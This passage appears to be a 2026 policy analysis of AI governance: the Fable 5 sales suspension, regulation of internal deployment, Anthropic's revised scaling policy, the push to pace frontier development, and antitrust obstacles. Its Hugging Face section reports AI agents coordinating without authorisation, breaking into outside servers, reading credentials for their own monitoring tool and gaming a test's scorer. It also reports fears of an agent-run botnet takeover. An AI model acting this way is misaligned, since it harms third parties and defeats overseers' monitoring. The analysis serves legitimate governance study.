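Days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable, with protections against favouritism. Anthropic objected that the June order had no such process. It also warned that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

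### What the suspension cost

Two days after the order, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift it. They included people from Adobe, Zoom and Google, which sells competing models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said companies had been using Mythos to find flaws before attackers learned to use such models, and that the ban left them less time to do so.

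Other customers were mostly just inconvenienced. Most customers had been able to use Fable for only three days. Greenberg Traurig told its clients to look for internal tools that called Fable automatically, and to disable them or switch them to another model. Some of those tools would have moved to Fable without anyone choosing it, because they always select the newest model.

Anthropic's securities filings don't show a clear loss of revenue from the suspension. In its prospectus for investors, Anthropic lists the June restrictions among the government actions that have affected it, and warns that similar actions could follow and cause "significant reputational harm" (Reuters, in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). A stronger warning, about "material revenue losses", concerns its dispute with the Pentagon.

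Anthropic's quarterly results are hard to connect to the suspension. The suspension fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when the company made an operating profit of $974 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The third-quarter loss came after Fable had returned and was mostly due to computing costs.

Growth slowed in the third quarter, to about 45 percent over three months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames disappointing models, stronger competition from OpenAI and customers' dislike of Fable's data rules, and doesn't mention the suspension. Those data rules are themselves a safeguard. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, and it admits that this hurts it with customers. This safeguard quite possibly lost the company more sales than the government's ban did. Weiss Ratings'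 *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* points out that the available revenue figures can't isolate the effect of such a short suspension.

Investors may care more about the next government order. Anthropic had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that buyers of those shares would have to consider the risk of the government turning off Anthropic's models at will. In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns of "disproportionate regulatory action" in response to its views on safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

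### Eighteen days

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

The only change to the product was a new classifier Anthropic trained, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests than before. Otherwise, as Bove observes, the market returned to roughly where it had been before the order.

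A longer ban would have been hard to sustain. Customers were already protesting, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The Next Web reported that several news outlets also attributed the reversal to fears that foreign rivals would catch up while a leading American model was off sale. This is the outlets' interpretation, not an official explanation, but it fits the administration's usual view of AI.

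A ban on one company's model also achieves less as time passes. On June 26, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and reported that it was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while producing about a third as much text. If Commerce had kept Fable 5 off sale into the autumn without also restricting OpenAI, customers could have bought a model with similar abilities elsewhere, and Anthropic would have borne most of the cost.

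Anthropic's own restriction has lasted much longer. In November, seven months after Anthropic first limited access, organisations still had to apply to use the latest Mythos model. The restriction is easier for Anthropic to maintain than a complete ban would be, because it can sell Fable to everyone else.

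## AI used inside companies before anything is sold

On July 9, 2026, the White House cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for general release. A day earlier, copies of GPT-5.6 and of a more capable model, both of which OpenAI was testing, had begun the main phase of an attack on Hugging Face. Officials had spent almost two weeks deciding who could buy GPT-5.6, but their restriction didn't cover OpenAI's internal use of its models.

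### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a problem set called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Some of the problems may have been impossible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that an internal research prototype led the attack on Hugging Face and that GPT-5.6 Sol took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* also attributes the incident mainly to "a highly capable, internal-only research model".

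Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for a tool that was monitoring the agents.

At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied a week of the agents' activity. They found 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages without authorisation, 700 of which joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers to the test, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so they could make those answers look legitimate. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, so at least part of the problem arose long before anyone could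 have bought the model.

OpenAI's staff had some warning. One team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. After another alert on June 27, on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI found the evidence on July 20 and admitted responsibility the next day.

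A ban on selling either model would not have stopped the test. A rule requiring safety tests before sale could lead to more tests of this kind, because regulators want to know how well a model can attack computer networks. Developers would probably run many of these tests anyway, so this is a weak argument against requiring them. But a government that requires dangerous tests also needs rules on how companies contain them.

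A limit on training would have prevented the attack only if it had kept OpenAI from building the prototype. Requiring the company to isolate and monitor models during testing would address the failure more directly and still let it train them.

### How much AI research AI now does

A company can also profit from a model without selling it, by using it to build the next one. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Amodei had already put the share of AI-written code at about 90 percent in 2025, so the figure depends on how that share is defined.

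In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Anthropic also polled 130 research employees in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without any AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that overall AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster, so a real fourfold gain would already be dramatic. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it observed.

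Staff surveys can't settle that disagreement. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately.

Tests with a fixed goal give firmer evidence about particular tasks. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

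In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

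It is harder to test whether a model can choose well what to work on. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to what the researcher had done 64 percent of the time. This comparison favours the model because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

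In September, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so the rapid growth is probably more informative than the exact percentage.

The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main estimate, as summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), is that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI and is confident that faster growth in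 training compute doesn't explain it.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. It also may not apply to messier work without clear answers. Even so, there is now evidence beyond the beliefs of Anthropic's employees that AI is speeding up AI development.

A company can do all of this work without customers. Anthropic got its best results in the coding test and the wrong-turn test with Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general sale.

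### What regulators can find out

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how the European, Californian and New York laws treat internal use. It also examines the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The table summarises the paper's findings.

| Rules | Coverage of internal use | When the company reassesses risk | What officials receive |
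|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably covers most of it, but the wording leaves doubt | When it judges that capabilities have changed materially | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents; a detailed model report only when a model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Covers it, but doesn't define "extensive" use | Quarterly summaries, plus triggers the company defines | Summaries of risk assessments and incident reports |
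| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California, plus a register of developers |
| Federal bill | Requires developers to provide material on request, but bars only release | Mainly before release | Code, data and model weights, if officials know to ask |

Scope is a problem because a company can start using a model before it finishes developing it. A model that writes code for its successor is both a research project and a working tool. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but a developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about when use becomes extensive. The federal bill's ban on deployment applies only when a model leaves the company's custody, so a company could use a powerful model internally for years without violating the ban.

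Fixed assessments work best for products that stay the same between versions. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses an internal model in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, yet the company can treat each change as too small to report. It can also make several variants of the model that each develop differently. The EU's Code fits this problem better because it requires a new assessment when capabilities change materially, but the company still decides what counts as material.

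Regulators would struggle to check those decisions. California and New York require summaries of risk assessments, but not the test results behind them. Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem in which officials can demand information only from companies the law covers, but may need that information to find out which companies it covers. This is less serious at today's frontier because only a handful of US firms build the most capable models, so officials know which companies to ask, though they don't know which unreleased models to ask about.

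Outsiders may notice when internal use goes badly wrong, as Hugging Face did, but Hugging Face still depended on OpenAI for an explanation. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's report appeared on August 26 but omitted the specific prompt the company had given the agents. Outsiders would have no such reason to ask questions about a model that speeds up research without harming anyone outside the company.

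### The EU AI Act and a company's own staff

The EU's rules are the hardest of the four to interpret. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that tests models for deception, examines them in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). The paper sets out the arguments for and against the Act covering internal use, and concludes that it probably covers most of it.

The EU AI Act covers providers that put an AI system "into service" in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system for their own use. A company that gives its engineers in the EU a new coding system could therefore have duties under the Act even if it never sells the system.

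The main objection is that, for general-purpose models, the same provision mentions only placing them on the market, so a lawyer could argue that lawmakers left out models that a company keeps for itself. Apollo replies by citing one of the Act's recitals, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that goes into service. Companies usually have to build a frontier model into such a system, connected to internal data and tools, to make it useful.

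Apollo reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly. A model built solely to study how deception arises might qualify, but one that helps develop the next commercial model would not. OpenAI could invoke the separate exclusion for testing over the attack on Hugging Face, but that exclusion covers only work done before any internal or external deployment, so it would not protect everyday internal use.

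Apollo's interpretation is plausible, but it relies heavily on a recital, and Apollo calls the question open. Kwon and Casper reach a similar conclusion partly by citing Apollo's memorandum, so their agreement is not independent support. Each of the four ways Apollo says the Act could apply also requires some connection with Europe, such as staff there who use the system or receive its output. A US company might avoid the Act by keeping a model and its output within its American offices.

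### Would a sales ban push the strongest models out of sight?

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies may release less as their models improve. If a model can do the work of scarce AI researchers, the leading company can use it to get further ahead, and selling it may be worth less than keeping it from competitors. A sales ban would strengthen the incentive to keep the model in-house, because the company could no longer earn money from it but could still use it for research, with some of the chips that had been serving customers.

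Outside scrutiny would also shrink. Customers, journalists, independent researchers and rivals look for faults in a product, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. A model used inside the company may have fewer safeguards and more power. Kwon and Casper point out that staff often use helpful-only versions, and that internal models may be able to change code or start training runs.

Companies have not yet withdrawn from the market as Stix and colleagues feared they would. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of what customers might do with it, and later put Fable on general sale with stronger safeguards. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 was too short to show how companies would respond to a long sales ban.

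One reply is that a developer can't afford to keep its AI in-house, because sales help pay for the next model. Anthropic's operations used $2 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2025 but generated $6.6 billion in the same period of 2026, according to Sacra, a private-company research firm, which cites Anthropic's share-sale filing.

Governments are more likely to ban sales of only the most dangerous models than to impose a broad ban. Anthropic kept selling Opus 4.8 while Fable 5 was unavailable. A developer in that position could use income from older products to pay for research with its strongest model. The argument that lost revenue would slow development is therefore strong for a broad, lasting ban but weak for a narrow one.

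Reporting requirements, such as California's quarterly summaries and the EU's incident reports, can cover models that are never sold. They give regulators something to investigate, though most of the information comes from the company itself.

A sales ban could also weaken some of the rules that cover AI used inside companies. A company would never have to give the EU a detailed report on a model it could not put on the market. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers above a revenue threshold, so a developer that lost all its sales for long enough could fall below it. Lawmakers could prevent this by basing the duties on research spending or computing power instead.

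Employees can reveal what a company leaves out. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns. A researcher who uses a dangerous model every day but has no safety role may not qualify for protection. Employees also have to recognise the danger. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June, but the people on call decided that the test could continue, and better legal protection would not have changed that decision.

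Resident evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its systems, don't have to wait for an employee to come forward. METR's work at Anthropic is good evidence that outsiders can assess internal use and publish conclusions the company may dislike. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

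Competition limits what such evaluators can tell the public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings, but readers could not check the evidence. A government inspector with a legal right of access could see the same material in confidence. Kwon and Casper cite the US nuclear regulator, which keeps inspectors at power plants.

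They also suggest that regulators could restrict a company's sales until it shows that it is following the rules on internal use. The restriction would put pressure on the company to follow those rules, even if regulators had no objection to the product itself. This would work only if the regulator could detect a breach and the company valued the lost sales more than the research it could do in the meantime.

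### Harms that depend on release

Misuse by customers is the clearest case for limiting sales. A fraudster who wants a model to write convincing messages, or an attacker who wants help breaking into a bank, first needs access to the model. The developer can deny access to both by selling to no one, or reduce the risk while keeping some of the benefits by selling only to vetted buyers. Limiting sales also reduces harms to ordinary users, such as bad medical advice or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

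Releasing a model also lets rivals distill it by training their own models on its answers. Keeping it internal prevents this, but rivals can still try to steal its weights. Kwon and Casper warn that a powerful internal model is an especially valuable target, and that competition discourages companies from spending the time and money needed to protect it. A thief could use the model without the safeguards that come with a commercial product.

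An employee may also misuse a model that is not on sale, but a company knows who its employees are and can record what they do, whereas a public product may have millions of users. Restricting supply therefore removes most opportunities for deliberate misuse, but it does little to prevent accidents in testing or slow internal research.

Restricting supply can also take tools away from defenders, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. Sherman (2026) notes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese open-source model helped defend Hugging Face against OpenAI's agents. A ban on releasing capable cybersecurity models might have denied Hugging Face that help, while leaving OpenAI free to run the prototype that led the attack.

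## Company promises to pause or slow down

A company can limit its own development without waiting for a law. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that none did because they couldn't trust the others to follow. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

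In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023. He says the models of the time couldn't deceive people or attack computers to any significant degree, so safety researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, though a convenient one for a company that was training such models. But governments could have used a six-month pause to start working out how to inspect a training run, which doesn't require a deceptive model.

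### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, about when the requested pause would have ended. The company promised stricter protections against misuse and theft if its models gained certain dangerous abilities, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon. It grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put the next level in place in time.

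In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's description of this promise as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Because the promise covered training, it limited development as well as sale.

Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

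The policy changed what Anthropic did, at least while the safeguards were not too burdensome. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic.

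### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, without the promise to pause. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's main reason for the change is that risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead with poor safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

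Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". The new policy took effect the same day the company's employees got an early version of Mythos Preview. The timing fits Anthropic's stated aim of rewriting the policy before it reached the higher safety levels, but doesn't prove a connection.

Anthropic (2026) gives several further reasons in a post published with the policy. One is that its tests of dangerous abilities were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't enough to show that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, and its results were still unclear, partly because more powerful models appear before such a study is finished. In doubtful cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway,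 but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking rivals or governments to do the same.

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. Instead, it found that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety efforts had made little progress in Washington.

Finally, no single company can provide some of the safeguards the higher levels might need. RAND, a US research institute, describes a security standard, SL5, that should stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and expects that developers would need help from national security agencies to meet it.

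This is an odd reason to drop a promise to pause, because the promise was meant for the case in which safeguards were unattainable. It makes sense only together with the argument about rivals. If adequate security is impossible for now, a company that keeps its promise has to stop for a long time, while its competitors don't have to.

Williams and Freund also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Ball and Ramakrishnan made a similar objection to laws that depend on proof that a model has dangerous abilities.

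### What remains: promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the new policy describes three situations in which Anthropic will respond to its competitors' actions. Two involve a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
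| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in March, and a competitor with weak safeguards is due to finish one in May. Neither promise applies, because the competitor is too close for the first and a single careless competitor cancels the second. Anthropic could go ahead. This situation is probably the most common one, since the leading companies are usually only a few months apart.

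The second promise could still help if each company would slow down if the others did but doesn't trust them to, as in the second version of the payoff example. This requires each company to know what the others are doing. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Some people lost trust in Anthropic over the change and complained that the company had made the old promise look more binding than it was. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it. But Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to pause, rather than announcing that its safeguards had fallen behind and continuing anyway. That is more honest than breaking the promise, but it gives outsiders little reason to rely on the next one.

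The default has changed, although defenders can point out that the exception about competitors had made the old promise conditional since 2024. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and needed evidence about its rivals before lowering them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and needs evidence about its rivals before raising them, so when it doesn't know what they are doing, the policy now favours carrying on instead of caution.

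Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise but came to view it more positively. They see three options Anthropic had if it couldn't meet its own standard. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. They also value the promise's replacement, a public list of safety goals and regular risk reports that cover some internal models. Anthropic's existing safeguards stayed in place.

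They still worry that a report admitting high risk won't get the same reaction from governments as an open pause would have, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also think Anthropic could have made promises that don't depend on rivals, such as keeping a minimum number of safety staff or requiring board approval before it releases models above a certain level. As it is, the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

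Their defence of the change would be more convincing if the old promise had been worthless. They come close to saying it was, since they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. But a promise that would be embarrassing to break can still make a company work harder on safeguards, as Anthropic says the policy did with ASL-3.

### The employees' letter

By June 2026, according to Felstead, Anthropic had written that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. It wanted several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop on the same terms. They would also need to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would decide.

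The attack on Hugging Face in July made the subject more urgent. On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about slowing down AI development. It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

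The employees asked for less than the 2023 letter did, since they didn't ask any company to slow down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

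The list of names is striking because these people run the research they want to be able to slow. It also shows how strong the competitive pressure is. If the chief scientists of competing laboratories all think they may need a way to slow down and still ask the government for one, appeals from outside were never likely to work.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One of his two reasons for changing his mind was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. This is the start of what researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he feared it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

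The second was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little economic damage, but Amodei thought that a more capable group of agents with similar tendencies could be disastrous. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also pointed out that other companies, including his own, had had similar but milder incidents.

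His plan for pacing, which he hoped would gain a year or two for safety work, had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
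3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, despite the difficulty of verifying that they comply.

Only the first step bound Anthropic immediately. Under that step, evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access. The company can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports.

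Embedded evaluators don't slow AI development by themselves. They can report that a company has broken a promise about speed, but as of September Anthropic had made no such promise. They matter more for the second step, because a company is more likely to hold back if someone it trusts can confirm that its rivals are doing the same.

Amodei also set an upper limit on the slowdown, which was the democracies' lead over China.

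### Nine hours of agreement

The heads of the other leading companies responded the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment".

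Altman was the most specific, promising that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. Altman had also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the idea without committing their companies to specific actions.

Political pressure may explain some of this speed. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to force a pause. Berkowitz suggests that endorsing restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

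### Has anyone slowed down?

OpenAI paused its own model training for a time in the summer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's statement that the attack on Hugging Face had forced the pause. But OpenAI was dealing with a security failure, and it hadn't decided to develop models more slowly in general.

In mid-August the whole frontier seemed quiet. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. These releases were 69 days apart, compared with 84 days between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic's releases came slightly faster after Amodei's essay. These dates are weak evidence about training, however, because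 the company had probably done much of the work on Mythos 5.2 by September.

The clearest evidence of slowing came on November 30, when Amodei announced in a follow-up essay that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment.

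Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, also reports a new limit on internal use. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay in which he argues that the delay is large, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He added that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

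Losing six weeks is a real sacrifice, and Anthropic accepted it nine months after declaring that it couldn't promise to pause alone. The two positions are compatible because a company can lose six weeks and stay in a race where competitors are months apart. A year's delay would be very different. Amodei wants an extra year or two for the whole field, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year.

The delay is also hard for outsiders to measure, because they have to take Anthropic's word for when pre-training would otherwise have started, unless its embedded evaluators confirm the date. The delay applies to pre-training, so the company can keep improving its existing models through post-training, which accounts for a growing share of recent gains. Customers can still buy everything Anthropic already sells, so the delay costs the company much less in the short run than withdrawing a product would.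 Gangwar, writing the day after the announcement, left open whether any other company would do the same.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

Amodei's second step raises a problem under competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. Felstead argues that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

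The danger depends on how companies design the pause. Under a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers then hear about the failure and stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem.

If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but each also has little reason to expect the others to stop. A signed agreement would be more dependable but carry much more legal risk. Felstead considers a middle option, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. This would be easier to defend in court than a signed agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

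To trust each other, the companies need firm commitments, a way to check compliance and a penalty for cheating. But a plaintiff could use all of these to prove that they had an illegal agreement.

A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust liability either. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on people who aren't customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

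On September 18, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They say the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" the agreement. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

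Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's remark as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

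Praise for the same essay from several chief executives is weak evidence of an agreement, especially because they never settled on a speed. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs, though companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs must also show that consumers lost something, which is difficult while the companies keep releasing better models.

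Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, because companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion, but would prefer a narrow one with conditions. Constantin notes that European regulators stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that their only comparable protection for agreements on industry standards applies to sustainability.

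An agreement to keep dangerous models off the market would probably face the same objection, since it also limits output. Competition law is therefore an obstacle to companies jointly limiting either development or sale. This obstacle mostly disappears if a government imposes the limit, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with each other.

### Should the leader set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of technology companies, accepts that Amodei is sincere but doesn't think he should be in charge of slowing AI down. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them once they got in its way. He also notes that Amodei's worry about AI didn't lead him to delay selling shares to the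 public.

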